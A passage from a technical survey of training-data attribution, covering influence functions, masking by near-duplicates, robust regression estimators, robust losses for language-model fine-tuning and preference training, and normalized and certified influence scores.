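A decisive set may exist even when a search fails to find one. Ruling one out requires proving a lower bound on the number of points that must be removed to reverse the conclusion. Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), Freund and Hopkins (2023), and Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) developed such bounds for the sign of a coefficient in least-squares regression, as Huang and colleagues recount. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the difference between the influence-function prediction and the result of refitting. If the largest change predicted for removing a given number of points, plus the largest possible error, is too small to bring the coefficient to zero, then removing that many points cannot reverse its sign.

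The first two pairs of researchers also produced upper bounds by finding a set that is large enough. Moitra and Rohatgi's method covers the space of possible coefficients with a finite net of candidates. For each candidate, it solves a linear program for the smallest total weight whose removal brings the coefficient of interest to zero. Each program is tractable because it allows a fraction of a point to be removed. Freund and Hopkins ran Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, on the problem with and without the restriction to whole points.

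The main obstacle is dimension. In theory, the number of linear programs grows as P^(P/2) for P coefficients, which is 100,000 when P is 10. On the data with 75,000 points, Moitra and Rohatgi's method took an hour with 50 inputs (presumably with a much coarser net than the theory requires), and the more reliable version of the Gurobi method took over an hour with 10. The extra time didn't produce better answers either. On measurements of about 130 sparrows, dropping a single bird changed the sign of a coefficient. The simple methods found this, but Moitra and Rohatgi's method and the Gurobi method both missed it.

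A faster exact method is unlikely. Moitra and Rohatgi proved that finding the smallest decisive number of points takes time that grows like N, the number of data points, raised to a power proportional to P. Such hardness results usually rest on an unproved assumption about computation that most computer scientists accept. They concern the worst possible data, so a particular data set may be much easier to check. The bounds all rely on the algebra of least squares, and they do not carry over to neural networks.

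### Near-duplicates in a language model

Retraining experiments show the same pattern in a language model without using an influence formula. Meeus and colleagues, who fine-tuned the 1,000 models described earlier, planted 100 groups of five near-duplicates among 1,000 unique question-and-answer records. All five records in a group had the same question. One had the true answer, and the other four each had that answer with one token replaced by a random one.

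A record's self-influence here is how much higher the average loss on it is for models trained without it than for models trained with it. Self-influence averaged 1.410 for unique records but only 0.495 for records with near-duplicates. By this measure, the models had memorized the near-duplicates much less. Yet their answers to the near-duplicates' questions averaged 0.363 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.070 for unique records.

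The design explains the low self-influence. Each model was trained on a random half of the data, so when a given record was left out, there was a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of its four near-duplicates was included. The comparison was therefore mostly between models trained on several versions of an answer and models trained on one fewer.

The effect also occurs without planted copies. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random halves of 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They then looked for images whose self-influence barely exceeded, or fell below, the influence of the next most influential image. In the clearest case, an image's self-influence was 0.6680, and the influence of a natural near-duplicate on it was 0.6681.

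### Templated refusals and repeated values

Refusals in fine-tuning data often follow a template, with the same apology and closing offer of help. Statements of a value may also recur many times in slightly different words. We should expect such examples to mask one another, though this is an inference from regression and the near-duplicate experiments, not a finding about refusals or values.

If a model trains on a thousand refusals that share a template, each refusal would have a low individual score, even though the group might be the main reason the model refuses. After training, the model gives the template a high probability, so each refusal has a small residual and a small gradient. Deleting one would also change little, because the other 999 still train the model to give the same response.

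The sum of scores would understate the group's effect by an amount that depends on how strongly the rest of the data supports the behavior. If the thousand refusals acted as exact copies in a linear regression with a combined leverage of 0.95, their joint effect would be 20 times the sum of their single effects. At a combined leverage of 0.1, it would be 1.1 times the sum. Real refusals answer different requests, so they are less alike than copies, and other training data may support or oppose the same response.

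The inference is weaker for values than for refusals. Meeus and colleagues' near-duplicates differed by one token, but two statements of the same value may share hardly any words. Such statements would mask each other only if they changed the model in similar ways, which similar meaning doesn't guarantee.

If masking does occur, it will push unusual examples toward the top of the ranking. A refusal with unusual wording has no near-duplicates to share its effect, so it can rank higher than any of the templated refusals. Someone reading the top 20 examples might then conclude that the model learned to refuse from a few odd refusals, when it learned mostly from templated ones far down the list.

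## What does robust reweighting do, and what does it cost?

Robust reweighting refits a model with lower weights on examples that fit badly or lie far from the rest, so that no small group controls the result. In regression it can undo masking, because the outliers stand out from a fit they have not distorted. But the simpler versions fail on the duplicated outlier, and all versions lose some information from good data. In neural networks, the examples that lose weight may be the only examples of something the model needs to learn.

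### Bounded influence and the breakdown point

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean of 4 and a median of 3. Changing the 10 to 1,000 raises the mean to 202 and leaves the median at 3. The mean changes so much because its influence function at a point z is z minus the mean, which grows without limit as z moves away. The median's influence function has a constant size and is positive for points above the median and negative for points below. Hampel's approach to robustness requires the influence function to be bounded, as the median's is, so that a small amount of bad data has only a small effect wherever it lies.

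An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far. One bad value out of five can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/5, or 1/n for n values. The median of five values breaks down only when three are bad, and in a large sample only when about half are. An estimator can have bounded influence and still break down when 5 percent of the data are bad.

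Robust methods are less precise when the data are clean. Statisticians measure this by a method's efficiency relative to least squares when errors follow a bell curve. Yu, Yao and Bai (2014), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give an efficiency of 0.64 for regression that minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, the counterpart of the median. This means it needs about 1.6 times as much data as least squares to be equally precise.

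### Huber's M-estimator, step by step

Least squares lets an example pull on the fit in proportion to its residual. Peter Huber's M-estimator does the same for small residuals but caps the pull of large ones. The usual way to compute it is iteratively reweighted least squares:

1. Fit the model by least squares and compute the residuals.
2. Estimate their typical size, s, as the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745. (For a bell curve, this equals the standard deviation.)
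3. Give an example a weight of 1 if its residual is within 1.345s of zero, and 1.345s divided by the absolute residual if not.
4. Refit with these weights, and repeat from step 2 until the fit stops changing.

The constant 1.345 gives an efficiency of about 95 percent. On the five numbers, the estimate starts at the mean of 4, moves to 3.57, 3.31 and 3.17, and settles at 3, where the 10 has a weight of 0.28. With 1,000 in place of the 10, the estimate also settles at 3.

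A Huber weight never reaches zero, so even an extreme outlier keeps a constant influence on the estimate. Redescending estimators reduce that influence to zero as the residual grows. John Tukey's bisquare, for example, uses the weight (1 − (e/cs)²)² for residuals e smaller than cs and zero beyond that. Setting c = 4.685 gives 95 percent efficiency.

Both methods weight points only by their residuals, and a high-leverage outlier can have a small residual. In the seven-point data, five points lie on y = x and two copies of an outlier lie at (10, 0). The least-squares slope is −0.25, and each outlier has a residual of only −0.89. Huber's cutoff is 1.78, so both outliers keep their full weight, while the weight of (1, 1) drops to 0.83 and that of (5, 5) to 0.62. After repeated refitting, the slope settles near −0.27, slightly worse than the least-squares slope. The bisquare's first step gives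 the outliers a weight of 0.96 and (5, 5) a weight of 0.62.

A better algorithm would not help, because the line with the smallest total absolute error is the wrong one. It passes through both outliers and (3, 3), with a slope of −0.43 and a total error of 8.57. The line y = x misses each outlier by 10, for a total error of 20.

Yu and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations with 100 points and a true slope of 1. When they set a tenth of the labels to 30, the mean squared error of the slope was 0.76 for least squares and 0.015 for Huber's estimator. When they instead moved a tenth of the points to (10, 50), the error was 13.2 for least squares and 13.6 for Huber's.

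### Limiting leverage as well

Generalized M-estimators, or GM-estimators, also reduce the weight of points with unusual inputs. Colin Mallows's version multiplies each example's capped pull by √(1 − h), where h is its leverage. But it also reduces the weight of points such as (10, 10), which are far out but fit the pattern and make the slope estimate more precise. Schweppe's version avoids some of this loss of precision by lowering the cap on the residual at high leverage, so a far-out point that fits well keeps its pull.

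Neither version helps much with the seven points. The two outliers split the leverage between them, so each has h = 0.455 and a Mallows factor of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for (1, 1). The slope converges to −0.26. Yu and colleagues note that the breakdown point of these estimators is at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of parameters. For a model with 999 parameters, that limit is 0.1 percent of the data.

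### Fitting the majority

High-breakdown methods find a line that fits most of the data well, however badly it fits the rest. Least median of squares minimizes the median squared residual. Least trimmed squares minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, with h chosen in advance. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, usually keep three quarters of the data, which gives a breakdown point of 25 percent. Keeping about half raises the breakdown point to 50 percent.

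Least trimmed squares with h = 5 recovers the slope of 1 in the seven-point data. The line y = x fits five of the points exactly, so its trimmed error is zero, and no other line has zero trimmed error.

A search for this line can get stuck. If we start from the least-squares line, drop the two points with the largest residuals and refit, we remove (5, 5) and (1, 1), and the slope falls to −0.38. Those two points still have the largest residuals, so repeating the step changes nothing. The standard algorithm, FAST-LTS, avoids this by starting from many small random subsets. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven points, 10 contain no outlier, and each of these leads directly to y = x. The probability that ten random starts all miss these pairs is about 0.2 percent.

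These methods are imprecise on clean data. MM-estimators, which Victor Yohai proposed in 1987, recover most of the lost precision in three stages:

1. Find a first fit with a high breakdown point, however imprecise.
2. Estimate the typical residual size from that fit.
3. Starting from that fit and holding the residual size fixed, compute a redescending M-estimate.

The last stage uses almost all the good data and gives outliers little or no weight because they lie far from the first fit. A point far from the rest of the data keeps its full weight if it follows the pattern.

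| Method | What it limits | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Slope on the seven points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Nothing | 1/n | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Least absolute residuals | Residual | 1/n | 0.64 | −0.43 |
| Huber M-estimator | Residual | 1/n | 0.95 | −0.27 |
| Mallows GM-estimator | Residual and leverage | At most 1/(p + 1) | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Least trimmed squares | Both, by ignoring the worst-fitted points | Up to 0.5 | 0.08 | 1 |
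| MM-estimator | Both, using residuals from a robust first fit | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |

The efficiencies come from Yu and colleagues. Least median of squares also gives a slope of 1, but its error shrinks so slowly as data are added that Hubert and colleagues give its efficiency as zero.

In practice, an MM-estimator may not keep both its high breakdown point and its high efficiency. In theory, raising its efficiency doesn't change its breakdown point. But *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) reports small experiments in which a nominal efficiency of only 87 percent led to very low breakdown and estimates close to those from least squares.

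### Finding the outliers from the robust fit

Once we have a robust fit, the outliers are easy to see. On the line y = x, both copies of (10, 0) have a residual of −10 and the other points have residuals of zero. The outliers' inputs also look more extreme when we leave them out of the mean and standard deviation. An input of 10 is 1.4 standard deviations from the mean when we use all seven points, and 4.4 when we use only the other five.

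Peter Rousseeuw and Bert van Zomeren turned this into a plot in 1990. As Hubert and colleagues describe it, the outlier map plots each point's residual from a robust fit against a robust measure of how far its inputs are from most of the data. Points with large residuals but ordinary inputs are vertical outliers. Points with unusual inputs are good leverage points if their residuals are small and bad leverage points if they are large. Both copies of (10, 0) are bad leverage points.

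Hubert and colleagues show the map for a regression that predicts one measure of brightness from eight other characteristics, using 56,744 stars from a sky survey. With ordinary residuals and distances, most of the stars seemed to follow a single trend. The robust version revealed a large group of bad leverage points, which turned out to be giant stars. Their measurements were correct, but giant stars behave differently from other stars.

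### Trimming and filtering during training

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) brought trimming to neural networks. The method trains a network, keeps a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest loss, retrains on them from a new random start, and repeats. This resembles the procedure that got stuck on the seven points, but it can work for networks because they tend to fit correctly labeled examples first, so bad labels have higher losses early in training. Shen and Sanghavi therefore stopped training early in the first four rounds on CIFAR-10.

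The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. A systematic error always replaces one class with the same wrong class, and a random error replaces it with any wrong class.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Iterative trimming | Training on the clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, systematic | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| 40%, systematic | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| 10%, random | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
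| 70%, random | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |

In these runs, Shen and Sanghavi gave the method the approximate fraction of the data that was clean. Discarding too many examples can lower accuracy. On a small set of handwritten digits with a tenth of the labels wrong at random, discarding a quarter of the examples gave 90.25 percent accuracy, compared with 92.5 percent for ordinary training.

Trimming by loss also fails when bad examples collectively pull the model toward them. A group of outliers can shift the parameters a long way only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most, scores each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction, removes the examples with the highest scores and refits the model.

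The tests used linear models with outliers designed to evade detection. On a spam classification task, the error without outliers was 3 percent. With 1 percent outliers, SEVER's worst error was 7.3 percent, while the other filters, including one that removed high-loss examples, had errors between 13.4 and 20.5 percent. In a regression on synthetic data with 10 percent outliers, the outliers' losses were well within the range of the clean data's losses. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they mainly removed good examples.

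Diakonikolas and colleagues also encountered masking. With 3 percent outliers, SEVER's error on the spam task rose as high as 13.5 percent under 6 of 48 attacks. The model initially classified some of the outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero, and SEVER could detect them only after removing others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4 percent.

SEVER's guarantees assume that bad data are a small share of the total. Bad data make up 29 percent of the seven points, and SEVER would remove (5, 5) first because that point's gradient is 1.6 times as long as either outlier's.

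### Robust losses for fine-tuning

Recent methods for language models mostly build the reweighting into the loss. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared losses of the form (1 − pᵅ)/α, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient at the output for that token then has size

pᵅ(1 − p)

As α approaches 0, this becomes the usual log loss, whose residual has size 1 − p. This size can't exceed 1, so the residual of a very surprising token is already capped, as in Huber's method. At α = 1 the size is p(1 − p), which falls back toward zero for surprising tokens, as in a redescending estimator. A token with probability 0.01 has a residual of size 0.99 under the log loss and 0.0099 at α = 1. The α = 1 loss has its largest gradients at tokens with probability one half, so it shifts the emphasis from outliers to examples near the decision boundary.

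Whether reweighting helps depends on how well the model already predicts the correct tokens. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Before training, the model assigned the correct tokens an average probability of 0.81. Its average score on five tests after training was 22.7 with the log loss and 36.5 with α = 1. Ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2, a form of trimming, gave 38.2. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the log loss and the α = 1 loss did about equally well.

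The result reversed on puzzles that require a model to read words drawn in patterns of characters, where the starting probability was about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 percent of them when trained with the log loss and none when trained with α = 1. The model needed to learn from the surprising tokens, but the robust loss gave them almost no weight. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a closely related method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, as a way to avoid fitting hard or noisy examples too aggressively, but that method's weights don't distinguish hard examples from noisy ones.

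### Robust losses for preference data

Contamination in preference data is usually a flipped label, and DPO gives pairs with flipped labels the most weight once the model has learned the true preference. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several remedies. One softens every label according to the expected error rate, another corrects the loss for the average effect of flips, and a third treats flipped labels as sparse outliers.

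Better results on noisy data don't always mean greater robustness. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), a reweighted loss called Dr. DPO ranked 58.8 percent of pairs correctly after training with 40 percent of labels flipped, compared with 55.2 percent for DPO. With no added flips, it already led by 66.2 to 63.6 percent. The flips lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points and DPO's by 8.4, so most of its 3.6-point lead on noisy data existed without them.

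Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, reweight individual tokens, since a rejected answer can contain good passages and a preferred one can contain mistakes. PORT ranks all the token probabilities in a batch from 0 to 1. At each position in a pair of answers, it then applies the weight

1.5 × exp(−0.3 × (rank of the rejected token − rank of the preferred token))

A position gets less weight when the model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one. Zhu and colleagues trained models on conversations about harmful requests with some of the labels flipped, then measured the share of answers that a separate model classified as safe.

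| Labels flipped | DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.53 |

PORT lost much less as the noise increased, though its reweighting is mild. The formula can only give weights between 1.11 and 2.02, so no token comes close to being ignored. Every weight is also above 1, which strengthens the overall preference signal and may explain some of the improvement.

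Zhu and colleagues' analysis also implies that reweighting should do harm near the start of training if label flips are random and affect fewer than half the pairs. Lowering a pair's weight at that stage removes more useful signal than noise, because the model's outputs don't yet distinguish flipped labels from correct ones it hasn't learned. Reweighting starts to help once the model separates most clean pairs by a wide margin.

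Other methods are designed to avoid overcorrecting. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that earlier robust losses were often too conservative because they guarded against too many kinds of error. Their method guards only against errors in the preferences. *PLC-DPO* (2026) allows a pair to be treated as a tie, so a doubtful label doesn't have to count as right or wrong.

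### Rare examples look like outliers

The main objection to robust reweighting is that it can't distinguish errors from accurate but rare data. Suppose both points at (10, 0) are accurate measurements. They agree with each other and are the only data for inputs above 5. Robust reweighting discards them, so the fitted line predicts 10 at an input of 10, where the true value is 0.

The same could happen with refusals. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 20 refusals of an unusual kind of dangerous request, and the model initially gives each refusal's key token a probability of 0.01. Under Li and colleagues' robust loss, those 20 tokens together start with about a fifth of the weight that one token has under the log loss. A model trained this way might never learn to refuse such requests. Li and colleagues didn't test refusals, so this is an inference from the formula and the puzzle results. PORT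 would do less damage because it can cut a token's weight by at most about a quarter, compared with a position where the two tokens rank equally.

Research on image classification gives the objection some support. *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-Center Loss* (2023) describes separating rare categories from noise as extremely difficult, partly because there can be as many noisy examples as rare ones. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found that leaving out the examples with the largest errors early in training could improve accuracy, especially when labels were noisy. But it advises caution when there is no separate data to check the result, because some of those examples may be the only ones of their kind, which is the case Feldman analyzed.

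A partial solution is to give doubtful examples less weight instead of dropping them. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) takes this approach, on the grounds that examples with large losses may be correctly labeled and even mislabeled images can be useful. But lowering the weight of a correctly labeled example still reduces how much the model learns from it.

For attribution, it is better to use the robust fit only as a diagnostic. This means training an ordinary model and a robust one on the same data, comparing their behavior, and reading the examples that lost the most weight. Nobody has to deploy the robust model, so a wrongly downweighted refusal does no harm, and a reader can recognize it as a good example. For example, Yu and colleagues related lung cancer deaths in 1950 to cigarette consumption in 1930 across 11 countries. The least-squares slope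 was 0.23 and the MM-estimate was 0.37. The gap came from the United States, which had the highest consumption but a fairly low death rate. Without it, least squares also gave 0.37. Comparing the two fits showed which country to investigate, but not why it was different.

Agreement between the two fits is harder to interpret, because outliers can control both. On the seven points, least squares and Huber's estimator give almost the same slope, and two outliers control each fit. Agreement suggests that a group of outliers isn't controlling the fit only if the robust method could have resisted that group, and robust losses for language models have no known breakdown point. Disagreement can also mislead, because two networks can differ through random seeds alone, and a robust loss reweights many ordinary examples as well as the outliers.

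### A robust model is a different model

Someone who wants to know why a deployed model refuses too much or gives harmful advice needs an explanation of that model, and robust training produces a different model. In the seven-point data, removing both outliers changes the least-squares slope by 1.25 but doesn't change the trimmed fit, which already excludes them. Both results are correct, but only the first explains why the least-squares slope is negative.

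Attribution on a robustly trained model would therefore tend to give low scores to the examples that caused the ordinary model's behavior. The robust model might not show the behavior at all, in which case there would be nothing to attribute. If a few strange examples caused the deployed model to give harmful advice, they should rank at the top of its attribution, even if they are unrepresentative.

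The robust fit can still help find candidates. In the seven-point data, its residuals identify the two outliers, and refitting the ordinary model without them then measures their joint effect. A robust explanation, by contrast, keeps the trained model and changes only how the scores are calculated, for example by normalizing them.

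## Can the scores themselves be made less sensitive to outliers?

The most common correction divides each influence score by a measure of how strongly the training example affects the model as a whole, without changing the trained model. An outlier that shifts every prediction then ranks high only if its connection to the behavior in question is unusually strong. This makes the rankings more specific to that behavior, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing an example.

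### Relative influence

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) proposed this correction because influence functions kept returning the same mislabeled or unusual examples for very different predictions. Plain influence ranks examples by how far f moves per unit of extra weight, regardless of what else that weight changes. *RelatIF* limits the total change to the model and ranks examples by how far each could move f within that limit.

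They measure the total change in two ways. One is the distance the parameters move. Changing an example's weight by ε moves the parameters by about ε times the length of H⁻¹∇L(z), and moves f by about ε I(z). If the parameters may move by at most δ, then ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖, where the double bars denote length. The largest possible change in f is therefore δ times

|I(z)| / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖

They call this ratio, with its sign, θ-relative influence. The other limit applies to the model's losses: how far they would shift, in squared terms, on data that follow the model's own predictions. The same argument then gives ℓ-relative influence:

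|I(z)| / √(∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z))

The denominator is the square root of the example's self-influence, ignoring its sign.

Plain influence projects the parameter change onto the gradient of f, and a very large parameter change has a large projection in almost any direction. Relative influence uses only the angle between the two, as cosine similarity does. In the earlier example, an unrelated outlier with a cosine of 0.01 outranked a relevant example with a cosine of 0.2 because the factor that depends only on the training example was 50 times larger for the outlier. ℓ-relative influence divides by that factor, so the relevant example scores 20 times as high as the outlier.

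Barshan and colleagues compared the two methods on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, listing the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists from plain influence contained only 4,869 different images out of a possible 50,000, and the model gave their labels a mean probability of 0.511. The lists from RelatIF contained 26,430 different images, and the mean probability was 0.928. Less overlap doesn't by itself make the lists more relevant, because picking five of the 50,000 training images at random for each test image would have produced about 31,600 different images.

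The evidence that RelatIF finds more relevant training examples comes mostly from reading the lists of examples it returns. In one test, a network that guesses the language of a surname labeled Vasyukov as Russian. To explain this, plain influence returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Bakai and Jugai, while RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov".

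### Cosine scores in language models

If we replace H with the identity matrix, θ-relative influence becomes the cosine similarity between gradients, apart from a constant for each query. This version takes less computation and is still competitive. *Influcoder* (2026) reports a test of seven methods on a language model with a billion parameters, in which gradient similarity was best at giving a high rank to a text that states the queried fact. *FrED* (2026) uses normalized versions of both TRAK and influence functions as baselines for image generators.

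TrackStar uses the ℓ-relative version, correcting the gradients for curvature before scaling them to equal length. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved the ten top-scoring passages, trained the finished model for one more step on each passage separately, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages chosen by plain dot products raised that probability by an average of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 1.95 when the gradients were scaled to equal length and 2.11 when they had TrackStar's full curvature correction as well. Without the scaling, the top ten often included long, irrelevant passages, whose gradients tend to be large.

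Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that normalizing the scores led to passages with larger effects on the answer, because normalizing favors passages with a narrow effect and could have missed some with a large one. They conclude that it mainly removes noise. However, their test measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, and leaving it out from the start could have a different effect.

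Scaling gradients to equal length doesn't help when an example ranks high for every query because of its gradient's direction, as happened with the music generators. Chang and colleagues therefore also estimate curvature partly from the queries' gradients. This shrinks about 1,000 of the 65,000 compressed directions, mainly ones the queries share, such as those for the prompt's wording. In a search through 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, this change raised the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten from 41 to 50 percent.

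### Correcting each token

A passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a few tokens can determine its direction even after scaling. The 8-billion-parameter model answered "English" when asked for the language of "Présent". One of TrackStar's top three passages for this answer was a web page repeating that an entry was only available in English and other languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that many slightly relevant statements in such passages add up to a high score.

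*Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) applies the correction to each token's gradient. Its adjusted influence function scales each token's gradient to unit length, adds the scaled gradients, and scales the sum to unit length. The score is the dot product of this normalized sum and the query's gradient, with no curvature matrix.

They tested it on biographies of invented people. After training on the biographies and on sample questions, the models answered new questions about birth dates, addresses and other details, and each method was used to find the biography that contained the answer. For the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjusted score ranked the right biography first for 95.6 percent of correct answers, compared with 21.9 percent for RelatIF and 12.2 percent for gradient cosine. Correcting the tokens without the final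 division gave 94.1 percent, so nearly all the improvement came from the token correction.

Liu and Yang also retrained models without individual biographies, and the expected biography was the most influential one for every correct answer they checked. In a harder task, models had to work out a birth date from the name of a festival. The adjusted score found the expected text for 50 percent of the largest GPT-2 model's correct answers, compared with 17.1 percent for RelatIF. But retraining showed the expected text to be the most influential only 13 percent of the time, so this comparison is only weak evidence about removal effects.

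Their explanation is that influence functions overestimate the effect of tokens with large gradients. When they retrained without texts that ranked high because of such tokens, the parameters sometimes barely changed. This is the opposite of the error in linear regression, where influence scores are too small for high-leverage points. Both errors could occur in practice. A token that a network has failed to learn keeps a large gradient until the end of training, but may have had little lasting effect on the parameters.

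### What normalizing discards

In linear regression, the residual is a factor of both the score and the denominator, so its size cancels and only its sign remains.

In the six-point example with an outlier at (10, 0), where f is the slope, the size of the ℓ-relative score is 0.89 for the outlier and 0.74 for the runner-up, (1, 1), out of a maximum of 1. If we move the outlier to (10, 9), close to the true line, both scores stay the same, but removing the point changes the slope by only 0.115, compared with 1.148 before. Normalizing takes away the advantage of a large residual, but it doesn't always demote an outlier. Here (10, 0) still ranks first because its input is so far from the rest.

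Without magnitudes, the scores of a group no longer add up to an estimate of the group's effect. Nor can anyone compare them with the change needed to reverse a conclusion, as Broderick and colleagues do with plain influence scores. The versions answer different questions:

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Plain influence | How fast does f change as this example gets more weight? |
| θ-relative influence | Which example moves f most for a given movement of the parameters? |
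| ℓ-relative influence | Which example moves f most for a given change in the model's losses overall? |
| Gradient cosine | Which example's gradient points most nearly in the same direction as the behavior's? |
| Adjusted influence | Which example's gradient points most nearly that way if every token counts equally? |

Only the first is meant to estimate the removal effect. This may matter little when the scores are used to rank examples. Barshan and colleagues removed the top training example for each of 100 test images of handwritten digits, and retrained a logistic regression each time. Removing the examples RelatIF chose changed the test image's loss by about four fifths as much as removing those plain influence chose (0.0084 or 0.0086, depending on the denominator, against 0.0106), a difference within the margin of error. It changed the losses on the training set by less than a tenth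 as much as removing plain influence's choices did. Someone debugging a model may want to find examples with that wider effect, and Barshan and colleagues suggest looking at both lists.

Discarding the residual can even help, because examples that a model fits well have small gradients, even when they matter a lot as a group. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this the low-loss penalty. They added 150 handwritten zeros, labeled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The trained networks labeled every new zero an airplane, while networks trained only on the photographs did so about half the time. But none of the four standard methods tested reliably placed the zeros among the five most influential examples for a new zero, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest. The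 networks learned the zeros so easily that the zeros' losses were often several orders of magnitude smaller than the photographs'. When Hammoudeh and Lowd divided each gradient by its length, the top five were consistently zeros.

The same thing happens on the seven points with two copies of the outlier. Plain influence ranks (1, 1) above both copies, while the ℓ-relative scores rank the copies first, at 0.83 each compared with 0.76 for (1, 1). Normalizing might therefore make each templated refusal easier to find, since their small gradients would otherwise rank them low. It wouldn't measure how much the refusals matter as a group.

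Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested group removal on ordinary photographs. They picked test images that models already mislabeled 10 to 20 percent of the time, so that the effect of removal would be visible. For each image, they removed the top-ranked training examples, retrained, and recorded how often the new models mislabeled it. Normalized rankings did at least as well as plain ones for every share of the data removed.

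An example the model fits perfectly remains a problem. Its gradient is zero under squared error, so plain influence gives it a score of zero and the normalized score is zero divided by zero. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) avoids this by starting with uninformative labels, gradually changing them all to the real ones, and adding up each example's influence along the way. A perfectly fitted example can then get credit for what the model learned from it. The method needs a model for each intermediate data set, though the paper reports that a few intermediate data sets are enough.

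### Certified rankings

An attribution ranking might also change if the training data had been slightly different. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) replaces each score with an interval covering every value the score could take if the data moved by up to a chosen distance. If two examples' intervals don't overlap, their order is certified, meaning no change within that distance can reverse it.

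The width of an interval depends on how fast the score can change per unit of distance. Li and colleagues work with TRAK scores, which have the form φ(query)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(example), where φ is a vector of gradient features and Q describes how those features vary across the training data. Multiplying by Q⁻¹ magnifies directions in which the data vary little. In their image classifier, the variance was about 270,000 times greater in the most variable direction than in the least variable one. With ordinary distance, a tiny shift in a low-variance direction could change a score greatly. The resulting intervals were so wide that they all overlapped, and Li and colleagues could not certify any of the ranking pairs.

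They then measured distance in units of the data's own variation:

distance = √((φ − φ′)ᵀQ⁻¹(φ − φ′))

A shift in a direction with little variation now counts as a long distance, which offsets the magnification. The maximum rate of change fell by a factor of 76, and Li and colleagues certified 68.7 percent of ranking pairs on CIFAR-10. The TRAK scores did not change. Part of the improvement comes from a narrower guarantee, since the new distance allows only very small shifts in the directions where the scores are most fragile. Li and colleagues also trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, so the certificates cover only a simple model.

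For a given query, the width of a score's interval is proportional to the square root of the training example's self-influence, so outliers have the least certain scores. Because ℓ-relative influence divides scores by the same square root, we can also read it as ranking examples by how large their scores are compared with their uncertainty.

Self-influence alone is useful for finding wrong labels. Li and colleagues corrupted 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels and ranked all 50,000 images by self-influence. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.970, which means that a randomly chosen mislabeled image had a higher self-influence than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one 97 percent of the time. The top fifth of the ranking contained 94.1 percent of the wrong labels. More than half of the images in that fifth, about 5,300, were correctly labeled, so a person would still have to check the labels.

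Li and colleagues equate self-influence with leverage, but they compute the features from the loss gradient, which includes the residual. The high losses of mislabeled images therefore probably explain much of the result.

A certified ranking is stable but not necessarily right. Sorting the training images by file name, for example, would give a stable ranking that had nothing to do with influence. Li and colleagues got mixed results when they retrained models without the top-ranked examples. On handwritten digits, this raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random examples. On a 5,000-image sample of CIFAR-10, it didn't consistently lower accuracy and sometimes seemed to stabilize it. They suggest that the top-ranked CIFAR-10 images were often outliers, ambiguous cases or labeling errors.

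### Influence without inverting the curvature matrix

Most of these scores still depend on an inverse curvature matrix, which for a neural network may not exist without damping. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse with random sampling:

1. Start at the trained parameters and take many small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the parameters back toward the start.
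2. Along the way, record f and the loss on each training example.
3. Score each example by the covariance between its loss and f, with the sign reversed.

If f tends to be high when the loss on an example is low, the example gets a positive score. This makes sense because extra weight on the example would lower its loss.

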